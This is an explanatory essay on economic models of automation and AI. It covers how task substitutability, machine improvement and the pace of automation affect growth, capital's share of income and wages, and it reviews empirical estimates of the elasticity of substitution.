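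The match between 0.35 and the actual US capital share is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the assumption that a unit of capital produces one unit of a task each year. If machines were half as productive, the ceiling on growth would be 5 percent, and capital's share at 2 percent growth would be 70 percent. The match also depends on σ. At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, an x of 1.4 percent gives 2 percent growth but a capital share of only 9 percent, and machines would have to be about 45 percent less productive to bring the share back to 35 percent. The model explains why the capital share can stay constant during automation, but not why it should be a third.

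### How special the balanced case is

Steady growth requires a constant x, which is a strong assumption because the number of tasks that machines take over each year has to fall in proportion to the number left. Suppose instead that machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year. This is 1 percent of the remaining tasks at first, 2 percent when half are left, and 4 percent when a quarter are left. With σ at 0.5, effective labour grows 2 percent a year at the start, then 4 percent, then 8 percent, and after a century no human tasks remain. The number taken over each year could fall as steady growth requires if the remaining tasks are increasingly hard to automate, but nothing in the model makes that happen.

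Growth stays steady only if automation is never complete. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income.

The pure case also assumes that machines never improve at the tasks they already do, but the evidence is strongly against this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's in key US sectors. Once machines do nearly all tasks, improving them lowers capital's share just as adding more machines does. At σ = 0.5, if machines improved by 3 percent a year, the share would halve about every 23 years.

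Aghion and colleagues acknowledge the problem and run two more simulations in which Z grows as well. In one, Z grows 2 percent a year and they choose the path of automation that holds the capital share constant for 150 years. For this to work, β must grow at exactly (1 − β)(1 − σ) times the growth rate of capital per worker, which they call a knife-edge condition. Income shares stay flat but growth keeps accelerating. The reason lies in the equation that a constant capital share implies:

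$$g_Y = g_Z + \beta g_K$$

If capital and output grow at about the same rate, growth is roughly 2 percent divided by (1 − β). That gives 2.5 percent when machines do a fifth of tasks and 4 percent when they do half. The factor 1/(1 − β) is Zeira's multiplier with β in place of α. When automation stops after year 150, growth falls back toward 2 percent and capital's share starts to decline. A constant capital share therefore does not guarantee that growth is balanced or will stay steady.

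In the other simulation, automation switches on and off every 30 years while Z grows steadily at 0.4 percent a year. During the active periods, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, which tends to raise growth and the capital share. During the pauses, the capital share drifts down. Aghion and colleagues highlight year 100, which falls in a pause soon after a burst of automation. Growth has slowed by then but the capital share is still high, which they say at least superficially resembles the recent United States.

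Trammell calls this exercise "rather ad hoc", and the criticism seems fair, since the model produces fluctuations because fluctuations were fed into it. According to the chapter, other parameter values can also reverse the later direction of the capital share. The exercise shows that the model can produce a pattern like the US one, but not that it explains that pattern.

Trammell also found several errors in the chapter, but none overturns its central conclusions, and both reviewers rated it highly. Aghion and colleagues agreed with all of the reviewers' points in their reply. The chapter still shows that automation can continue indefinitely, and machines can end up doing almost everything, without any break in growth or collapse in labour's share. However, most paths for automation and machine quality do not produce this outcome.

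### New tasks and better machines

The balanced case relies on people crowding into a shrinking set of tasks. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) reaches balanced growth without that, because new tasks for people keep appearing in its model. Research can either automate existing tasks or create new versions of tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, machines might do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks. In a given year, machines take over two more, two old automated tasks become obsolete, and firms introduce two new tasks that need people. Machines still do 60 of the 100 tasks at the end of the year.

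Steady growth requires the two kinds of research to keep pace with each other, and in this model they tend to return to balance. When automation gets ahead, it lowers the cost of producing with labour. That makes further automation less profitable and new labour tasks more profitable, so researchers shift toward creating new tasks. This is an advantage over Aghion and colleagues' model, which simply assumes the right pace of automation. But if capital is too cheap relative to labour in the long run, the balance is not restored and machines take over all the tasks.

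In a summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo add that this force is not guaranteed to be strong enough, and that unbalanced growth may hurt workers. The mechanism also assumes that people have an advantage in new tasks when those tasks first appear. If machines could do new tasks from the start, creating more of them would not restore labour's share.

It is hard to tell from historical data which model is closer to the truth, partly because they count tasks differently. Designing a website looks like a new task in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but under Jones and Tonetti's broad definitions it could be a more productive way of doing an old task, such as advertising a shop. The models still differ in what they imply for the future. Labour's position depends on a steady supply of new work in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, and on the last few old tasks being hard to automate in Jones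 and Tonetti's.

A third route adds improvements in machines, which the pure case leaves out. Automation lowers B by spreading capital more thinly, and better machines can offset this. If machines improve at exactly the rate at which B falls, the two effects cancel, leaving only the growth in effective labour. Better machines then reduce capital's share as fast as automation raises it. Benjamin Jones, one of the chapter's three authors, and Xiaojie Liu develop this idea in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In their model, capital both takes over more tasks and becomes more productive, and the combination can produce balanced growth.

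This is closer to how automation has worked in practice, since machines such as tractors kept improving after farmers adopted them. Aghion and colleagues say an exact offset looks like an unlikely coincidence, but they point to a 2017 model by Gene Grossman and colleagues in which something similar is the best choice for the economy.

In the chapter's simple version, the offset also runs out. With σ = 0.5 and x = 1 percent, the offset requires machines to improve 2 percent a year when they do half the tasks, but only about 0.7 percent when they do three quarters and 0.2 percent when they do nine tenths. As automation expands from half the tasks to nearly all of them, machines can become only four times as productive. If they improve more than that, capital's share eventually falls, because too few tasks remain for further automation to push it back up.

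## What happens if some tasks are never automated

In the task model, steady growth requires automation to continue forever without ever being complete. Jones and Tonetti compare this case with two others on a diagram that orders tasks from easiest to hardest for machines. A curve shows how productive machines are at each task relative to people. The curve rises as machines improve, and machines take over a task when the curve at that task rises above the cost of capital relative to the wage.

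The three cases differ only in how useful machines are at the hardest tasks, at the right-hand end of the diagram. If machines are useless at a whole group of tasks, people keep those tasks forever. If machines are at least slightly useful at every task, they take over all of them once wages have risen far enough. In the intermediate case, machines are useless only at the last task, and people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

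### People keep some tasks forever

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. This is a much weaker claim than saying these tasks will never be automated.

If people keep doing 5 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, which they chose by introspection to fit the slow improvement they find in past data. Labour's share of income goes to 100 percent, because by then extra machines no longer add to output.

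Output can still rise a great deal before growth slows. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in 2023 machines did 81 percent of tasks in US private business and capital received 42 percent of income. Starting from there, with σ at 0.3 and displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks, unlimited machines would raise output per person by these factors:

| Tasks people keep forever | Output per person, as a multiple of today's |
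|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 85 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 |

These gains come on top of any improvement in people's own work. At 5 percent, the gain equals about 108 years of growth at 2 percent a year. The result depends on the estimate that machines do 81 percent of tasks today, a rough figure that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT about lists of tasks. If machines did only 60 percent, the gain at 5 percent would be about 25-fold.

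### Machines take over every task

Once machines do everything, output is proportional to capital, Y = AK, where A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. As before, people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate

$$g_K = \frac{sY}{K} - \delta = sA - \delta$$

If A itself grows at a rate g, output growth is the sum of the two:

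$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

With investment at 20 percent, depreciation at 5 percent and A fixed at 1, growth has the 15 percent limit from the previous section. If A instead rises by 3 percent a year as machines improve, growth starts at 18 percent. It reaches 38 percent after 23 years, when A has doubled, and 78 percent after 46 years, when A has doubled again. Growth keeps accelerating because better machines produce more output, which is used to build more machines.

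Output remains finite at every date in this example, however fast it grows. It could become infinite at a finite date only if higher output made machines improve faster, for instance by funding more research.

### People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero

The steady-automation model is one example of the middle case, but it takes the pace of automation as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace instead depends on a feedback loop in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Growth can settle down or explode, depending on how strong this loop is.

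They measure its strength with a number Φ. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the resources going into research rise by 1 percent. Research receives a fixed share of total output, which grows at the rate of output per person, g, plus the rate of population growth, n. On a balanced path, therefore,

$$g = \Phi\,(g+n), \quad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

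Suppose Φ is 0.5. A 1 percent larger population raises output per person by 0.5 percent, the extra research money raises it by another 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 1 percent. If the population grows 1 percent a year, output per person also grows 1 percent a year. With the same population growth, output per person grows 4 percent a year when Φ is 0.8 and 19 percent when it is 0.95. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop adds more than the last and growth explodes, even with a constant population.

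Φ depends partly on how hard it is to find new ideas and how steeply machines' productivity falls toward the last task. Jones and Tonetti assume that, near the last task, machines' productivity on a task is proportional to the share of tasks harder than it, raised to a power μ. Capital's share of income then settles at 1/(μ(1 − σ)). A higher μ makes the last tasks harder for machines, which lowers capital's share and weakens the loop.

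Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 if machines improve as they have in US private business, and at about 2 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The lower figure is too close to 1 to rule explosive growth in or out. Their paper gives μ as 3.46, which would make Φ about 1.13 and growth explosive. But the paper's other results fit a μ of 3.93, a value it lists for a different parameter, so the two labels were probably swapped. An error that lowers Φ is just as easy to imagine. Jones and Tonetti also give a formula that links Φ to the current rate of automation, and halving that rate lowers Φ to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent.

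### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) relates these cases to the complexity of human work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. The paper divides work into very small tasks. The seemingly new job of writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of old tasks such as reading, judging a result and deciding whether to try again. The paper then orders tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each. In the model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially, as computing power has.

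If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the automation threshold eventually passes it and machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh expect a maximum because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If complexity has no maximum, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh note that society might also reserve some work for people, such as that of priests or judges, even when machines could do it.

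A long tail of complex tasks can produce the constant automation rate that steady growth requires. Suppose the maximum task complexity machines can handle rises tenfold every decade, and each tenfold rise lets them take over a tenth of the remaining tasks. People's share of tasks then falls by about 1 percent a year forever. The rate stays constant only if the tail has the right shape, which nobody has measured.

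Wages also depend on the number of machines. The table uses the earlier economy, with 10 units of capital per worker and σ at 0.5, and assumes the capital stock is fixed.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 85% | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Automation at first raises wages, because plentiful capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once more than 70 percent of tasks are automated, wages fall as workers crowd into too few tasks. At 91 percent, the remaining tasks are so crowded that some people go back to work that machines can do, where a worker earns no more than a machine. Wages are then almost 80 percent below their peak, even though machines still can't do 9 percent of tasks. The point at which workers return to automated tasks depends on capital per worker, not on σ.

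More capital moves the economy back toward high wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI automates most tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of unautomated tasks. Wages collapse, then start growing again after about nine years, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce. Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough.

In a simulation of business as usual, people's share of tasks falls by 1 percent a year and output grows about 2 percent a year. Two other simulations assume full automation within 20 years and within 5, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. In both, wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster one, and output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year.

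That growth requires that people can make more of every input. In another version, Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. As capital accumulates, each extra machine has fewer minerals to work with, so investment eventually stops being profitable and growth ends. Wages also fall to the return on capital, even if the complexity of tasks has no limit. This version leaves out technological improvements that would let machines use fewer minerals, so it shows that scarce materials could stop growth but is little help in predicting when.

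### When computing power can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computing power can eventually do any task at a finite cost. For physical work, computing power here includes the energy the task takes. The quantity of task ω is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where L(ω) is the human work and Q(ω) the computing power used in the task, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. The cost α(ω) can be enormous, as it might be for a therapist whose patients value human contact. Total computing power grows without limit.

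Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output is a function F of the quantities X(ω) of all tasks ω. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the task's quantity or its marginal product, ∂F/∂X(ω), does too. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo's possible examples of bottlenecks are energy production, logistics and science, and the examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

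Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than that of a weak link. In the CES formula with any finite σ, if the quantity of one task stays fixed while output grows without limit, the task's marginal product also grows without limit. Every CES task is therefore a bottleneck, even when σ is above 1 and no task is a weak link. A task can be supplementary only under a different production function, such as one that adds the task's output to everything else.

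If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would rise without limit as the economy grew, while the cost of the computing power to do it would stay bounded. At some point using computing power would become profitable, so machines eventually start doing every bottleneck task. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because if machines only did more of the tasks they already did, the economy would become increasingly short of the others.

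When all tasks are bottlenecks and all workers are alike, output becomes

$$Y = A(Q + cL)$$

where A is output per unit of computing power and c is the computing power needed to replace one worker. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of limiting it. Output grows as fast as computing power in the long run, and a worker earns Ac, the value of the computing power that the worker saves.

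If 100 workers each save one unit of computing power and A equals 1, labour receives half of all income when there are 100 units of computing power. Its share falls to 10 percent with 900 units and 1 percent with 9,900, although wages do not change. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. All human brains together would then account for almost none of the total, and labour's share would be close to zero. People can keep doing supplementary work, but this can't stop the decline because their pay can never exceed the cost of replacing them.

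Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they would be in an economy with no computing power. If they were lower, a group of workers could produce more by leaving and working without computers. The result still allows wages to fall from a peak, as in the table above, where they start at 1, rise to 4.7 and return to 1. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

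Restrepo finds that the path wages take during automation depends on which resource is scarce. If computing power is scarce, each worker's wage moves smoothly as machines take over one task after another. If computing power is plentiful but new methods are scarce, the wage drops suddenly when a method arrives for the worker's last task.

Restrepo finds no growth explosion, even with automated research, but that result depends on taking the growth of computing power as given. If people instead spend a fixed fraction of output on computing power, the formula for Y = AK applies and growth accelerates whenever A keeps rising. Thompson and colleagues also criticise this assumption, arguing that computing power may grow more slowly than in the past as chips approach physical limits, and that machines may remain too expensive for many tasks they could technically do.

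They also point out that machines might never replace athletes, because people watch sport for human effort. Growth could continue anyway if sport is supplementary. The same may or may not be true of kindergarten teaching, which is on Jones and Tonetti's list. A task that is never automated limits growth only if people would pay ever more for it as they got richer, which Jones and Tonetti assume in their formula.

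### Physical tasks

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) objects that physical work may resist automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abilities people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. Bara assumes that for some physical bottlenecks no amount of computing power is enough, so α is infinite. Bara also models output as a Cobb–Douglas combination of cognitive and physical work. Under these assumptions, labour keeps a constant share of income, equal to the weight of physical work in the formula.

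Bara's conclusion depends on assuming that the physical cost is infinite. Restrepo's model allows costs to differ between tasks by any finite amount. When Bara makes the physical cost finite in a numerical example, labour's share eventually goes to zero, as it does in Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox alone therefore supports a long delay rather than a permanent exception.

Bara also assumes σ = 1, so if physical work has a weight of one half, output still grows at half the rate of computing power, however scarce physical workers are. With σ below 1, the same permanent human tasks would eventually limit growth to the rate at which people improve, and labour's share of income would approach 100 percent.

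The length of the delay is very uncertain. In Bara's example, machines become able to do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. But Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second and then uses 10²² operations per year in the calculation. Correcting this reduces the 92 years to about 6. The example also assumes a workforce of only half a million people. With 3 billion workers, the corrected figure would be about 49 years. The calculation therefore provides no real evidence about timing.

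### Machines that learn from production

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study machines that get better at a task by learning from records of it. Each unit of a task adds to the stock of data about it, and machines' productivity at the task is proportional to that stock raised to a power η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, ten times as much data makes machines about 58 percent more productive.

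When tasks are complements, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero. The economy does more of the tasks that machines do badly, because those tasks limit output. Doing them generates the data that machines lack, so workers train the machines that replace them. With a fixed stock of capital, people's share falls very slowly in the long run. At η = 0.2, the elapsed time has to increase about sixteenfold for that share to halve.

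Letting people invest in new capital changes the result completely. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can then become infinite at a finite date, by which time machines do every task. More output creates more data, which makes machines more productive, and people invest part of the gain in more machines. Near the end, output per unit of capital behaves like

$$A = Y^{\omega}$$

with ω above zero. Even a small ω is enough. Suppose ω is 0.1, so that doubling output makes capital only 7 percent more productive. If machines already do everything, with investment at 20 percent, depreciation at 5 percent and A starting at 1, growth begins at about 17 percent a year and output becomes infinite after about 52 years. With A fixed, growth would have stayed at 15 percent.

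The proof requires that data never wear out, investment continues, and machine productivity rises without limit in every task. It also assumes that tasks are all alike and don't share data, although Farboodi and colleagues expect the explosion to occur even without that simplification.

Unlimited productivity is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. AI systems make fewer errors as their training data grow, and Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the inverse of the error rate, an assumption they call substantial. But once a machine makes no errors, reducing errors can't raise its productivity further. If productivity levels off for that reason, growth settles at sA − δ, a rate that may be very high but no longer rises. Scarce materials could stop it sooner.

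### Why the cases look alike for decades

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on private business, the three cases produce indistinguishable growth for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti fit all three cases to the same history, so the cases differ only in how well machines will perform the last few tasks, which hardly affect growth while many other tasks remain. The paths separate within a few decades if the simulation instead assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

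A simpler example has the same property. Suppose people now do 20 percent of tasks in three economies, and machines take over 1 percent of those tasks in the first year. In the first economy, 2 percent of all tasks are never automated. In the second, people's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the third, machines do every task after about 264 years. The table shows people's share of tasks and, in brackets, annual output growth when σ is 0.5 and machines are plentiful.

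| Years from now | People keep 2% forever | Share shrinks toward zero | Machines take over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.6% (1.9%) | 15.6% (2.0%) | 15.5% (2.1%) |
| 50 | 12.3% (1.9%) | 12.1% (2.0%) | 12.0% (2.1%) |
| 100 | 7.9% (1.7%) | 7.4% (2.0%) | 6.9% (2.3%) |
| 200 | 4.0% (1.1%) | 2.7% (2.0%) | 1.6% (4.1%) |

After 25 years, the growth rates of the two most different economies differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Recessions and data revisions change measured growth by far more than that, so an economist with 25 years of data could not tell which economy the data came from.

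## How easily tasks substitute for one another

Growth data can't yet show which of these economies resembles the real one, but prices and quantities provide some evidence about σ. Its value greatly affects growth. Nordhaus simulated an economy in which machines become 10 percent more productive each year and the workforce stays constant. An elasticity of 1.25 between machines and labour is enough to make growth extremely fast after about 70 years.

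Nobody observes σ directly, because no statistical agency records the price and quantity of every task. Economists have data on machines and workers, so most estimates start from those data.

### Machines and workers as a stand-in for tasks

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the percentage by which capital per worker rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of renting machines. Jones and Tonetti show that it would equal σ if the set of automated tasks never changed. But higher wages also lead firms to automate more tasks, so this elasticity should be higher than σ.

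The measured elasticity of substitution between capital and labor can be much higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks. Suppose σ is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks and the tasks are otherwise alike. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, capital per worker rises by 0.3 percent, even without new automation. If the wage increase also leads firms to automate another 0.1 percent of all tasks, capital per worker rises by a further 0.4 percent, because machines now do more tasks and workers fewer. An economist who compared the total rise in capital per worker with the rise in relative wages would estimate an elasticity of 0.7.

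An estimate of 0.7 is therefore only an upper bound on σ. The true value could be 0.6, 0.3 or even 0, depending on how many tasks firms are close to automating, which nobody has measured. A short-run estimate may be close to σ itself, because firms can't change their methods much within a year.

Even the ceiling is hard to estimate, because technology changes at the same time as wages. Under competition,

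$$\log\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma_{KL}\log\frac{w}{r} + (\sigma_{KL}-1)\log\frac{B}{C}$$

where σ_KL is the elasticity between capital and labour, w is the wage and r is the rental cost of capital. As before, B and C measure how much each unit of capital or labour counts. Economists can observe everything in the equation except σ_KL and the last term.

Suppose wages double relative to machine costs over 30 years, and capital per worker doubles too. If technology favoured neither capital nor labour, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If instead inventors found ways for machines to do more tasks, and capital per worker would have risen by only 41 percent without those inventions, the elasticity is 0.5.

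Nordhaus's estimate of the elasticity of substitution in US business outside farming between 1948 and 2014 depends on the assumption about technology. The estimate is 1.08 if technology favoured neither input, and 0.66 if it shifted steadily toward one of them.

### Estimates for capital and labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that most macroeconomic models assume. But less precise estimates tended to be higher. If researchers report all their results, imprecise estimates should be too low about as often as they are too high. The likely explanation is publication bias, in which researchers and journals favour positive, statistically significant results.

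Correcting for publication bias lowers the average estimate to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to methods they consider better, which lowers it to 0.3, with a 95 percent upper limit of 0.6. Two choices of method are enough to produce this second drop. One is to compare industries instead of countries, and the other is to use data on how firms' demand for capital responds to its cost, not just how their demand for labour responds to wages.

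Jones and Tonetti cite the 0.3 figure to support their choice of σ = 0.3. The drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is less secure than the correction for publication bias, since Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as best practice is subjective. But if 0.3 is the elasticity between capital and labour, σ should be even lower.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, build up from individual factories to US manufacturing as a whole. They use the US Census of Manufactures from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how plants replace workers with machines and how customers respond to prices. When wages rise, each plant buys some machines, and customers move toward plants that need fewer workers. The sector's elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is a weighted average of these two responses. If the elasticity within plants were 0.4 with a weight of 0.9, and the elasticity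 of customer demand were 3 with a weight of 0.1, the sector's elasticity would be 0.66.

Oberfield and Raval's estimates of σ for US manufacturing range from 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of customers switching between plants, which is another reason to expect a lower σ within a single plant. A 2014 version of the paper found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries, so the US figure may not apply elsewhere. Even within the United States, manufacturing accounts for only about a tenth of GDP, and most of the cognitive work that AI might automate is in services.

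Young (2025) covers more of the economy. According to Jones and Tonetti, Young used US industry data on capital, labour, and purchased materials and services, with a nested CES formula that allows different elasticities between different inputs. The estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.4 to 0.5. Young also found that the productivity of capital appeared to fall over time, which fits the capital-depleting effect of automation.

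These studies make it fairly likely that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. If the elasticity between tasks, σ, is lower still, tasks are complements. The estimates are much less useful for choosing between a σ of 0.3 and one of 0.5, although the one-off gain from unlimited cognitive work is 19 percent at 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5.

### Estimates across occupations

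Another approach is to measure substitution between kinds of work. Humlum (2019) studied Danish firms that adopted industrial robots and estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 across three broad groups of occupations. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5, a value they trace to Humlum. They also cite Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), who found an elasticity above 1. That study used changes in US wages and computer use between 1984 and 2003, with about 30 occupations.

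The two results need not conflict, because narrower categories are usually closer substitutes. A shop can replace some cashiers with sales assistants more easily than it can replace its sales staff with electricians. The elasticity across broad groups is more relevant if AI automates cognitive work as a whole, and the elasticity across narrow groups is more relevant if it automates only a few kinds of office job. Neither elasticity is exactly σ, because an occupation contains many tasks.

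Research on a related question, how easily skilled and unskilled workers substitute for one another, suggests caution about estimates above 1. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) gathered 729 estimates, which averaged 1.9. After correcting for publication bias and for errors in the data that push estimates up, they put the US figure at 0.6 to 0.9. This is a reason to give little weight to a single estimate above 1, such as that of Burstein and colleagues, though it doesn't show that theirs is wrong.

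### The share of income going to computers

The estimates so far mostly come from moderate changes in wages and prices. The price of computing has changed much more, and computers' share of US private business income has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since the dot-com years. Jones takes this as a sign that σ is below 1.

The size of the fall in computers' share of income fits σ = 0.3 less well. If computers keep doing the same set of tasks, the ratio of their income to all other income changes in proportion to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. If the price of computing fell 10 percent a year relative to everything else for 25 years, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced the share from 4.3 percent to about 0.7 percent. A drop to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.86.

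Computers now do more tasks than they used to, including bookkeeping, navigation and film editing, and this raises their share of income. With σ at 0.3, the share would be 3.0 percent today if the range of tasks they do had grown a little more than fourfold since 2000. The data therefore fit either a low σ with a lot of new automation or a σ near 0.86 with none. As long as the range of tasks computers do hasn't shrunk, 0.86 is an upper limit on σ. A faster fall in prices would put the limit closer to 1.

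Other things could also explain the falling share:

- The year 2000 was the peak of an investment boom, when firms may have bought more computers than they needed. Starting from the 3.7 percent of the mid-1990s raises the upper limit on σ to about 0.93.
- Nobody observes what a firm's own computers earn. Statisticians estimate it from the value of the equipment, how fast it loses value and an assumed rate of return.
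- Some of the income that computers make possible may appear elsewhere in the accounts, for example as profits from a search engine or a brand.

Computers' share of income may soon rise again. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. If the new data centres earn a normal return, the share should rise. That would not prove that σ is above 1, because AI taking over new tasks would raise the share even if σ were low.

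### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six signs that information technology was about to set off explosive growth and checked them with data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes an updated set of indicators, *Tracking the economic singularity*. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the update of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
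|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Unclear | Dropped as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Yes, on its earlier trend |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because it could fall instead |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Yes, on several measures |
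| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped as too hard to track |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and found that growth would not pass 20 percent a year for about a century or more. This forecast is weak because what happens once machines can do work they have never done can't be predicted from past trends.

The first sign concerns substitution most directly, and Nordhaus could not settle it. He compared changes in the price of each type of capital with changes in its share of the total capital stock. Between 1989–2000 and 2000–2015, the resulting elasticity fell from 1.05 to 0.60 for computers and from 3.64 to 1.25 for software. These figures measure how easily firms replaced other equipment and buildings with information technology, not how easily they replaced people with it, so a value above 1 for software is compatible with a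 low σ.

Of the Stanford tracker's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both have been rising for a long time. The tracker compares recent data with a flat path at the 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can count as strong evidence.

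Information-processing equipment's share of all business equipment has also recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. This can be consistent with the fall in computers' share of income because the tracker uses the value of the equipment that firms own. That value rises as soon as firms build data centres, whether or not the data centres earn much.

### Whether the estimates apply to very large changes

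Estimates of σ from wage changes of a few percent, or even a doubling, may not apply when a task becomes a thousand times cheaper. Economists use the CES formula partly for convenience, and σ stays the same in that formula however large the change.

Small departures from the formula can have a very large effect on output. In the insurance office with σ at 0.5, output stays below 2 no matter how much pricing output grows. Now suppose that 1 percent of the office's initial output comes from policies that pay a fixed sum whenever the wind passes a certain speed, and so need pricing but no inspection. An economist would measure the office's elasticity as 0.505, which no real dataset could distinguish from 0.5. But if pricing output rises a hundredfold, total output is 2.96 instead of 1.98, and if it rises a millionfold, total output is about 10,000 instead of just under 2.

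The example assumes that customers would value the ten-thousandth fixed-sum policy as much as the first. They almost certainly wouldn't, and demand would then limit output. The elasticity could also fall as the change gets bigger, since firms presumably make the easiest substitutions first. So the objection makes the ceiling less certain but doesn't show that it is too low.

The computer data are stronger evidence here because they cover a far larger price change than the wage studies do, yet computers' share of income did not grow after 2000. This is the best evidence that tasks remain complements even after very large changes, although it comes from a single input that could do only narrow kinds of work for most of the period.

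Firms can also redesign work, and this takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into tasks and jobs. AI can carry out several consecutive steps, called a chain. For example, AI might draft a report and format it, with a person checking the facts in between. Even if the person checks facts better than AI does, the firm may give all three steps to AI to avoid handing the work back and forth. A modest improvement in AI could then shift many steps from people to AI at once, and estimates based on the old way of working would not predict this shift.

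Some existing estimates allow for redesign. Raval (2019), in *The micro elasticity of substitution and non‐neutral technology*, compares US factories in places with different wages. These differences can last for years, which gives factories time to reorganise. Raval's evidence still contradicts the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the elasticity is 1. But local wages differ only moderately, and the factories could choose only among methods that already existed.

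In the task model, giving the fact-checking step to AI counts as more automation and doesn't change σ. Jones and Tonetti can therefore use a σ of 0.3 and still accept that firms will find ways around today's weak links. But if firms keep redesigning work, the formula for the gain from unlimited output of some tasks describes only the first effect of a breakthrough, even if the estimate of σ is accurate.

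Much of the disagreement is then about the pace of automation. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. Such a forecast doesn't require a high elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ).

A single σ for all tasks is also unrealistic. Two ways of advertising a shop may substitute easily for each other, while neither can replace its wiring. Suppose that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, and that σ is 2 between cognitive tasks but 0.3 between cognitive work and everything else. If AI makes the output of half the cognitive tasks unlimited and the displaced workers stay idle, total output rises by 19 percent. Automating all cognitive work would raise it by the same amount, because the unlimited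 tasks can replace the other cognitive tasks. If σ were 0.3 between all tasks, automating half of the cognitive tasks would raise output by only 8 percent.

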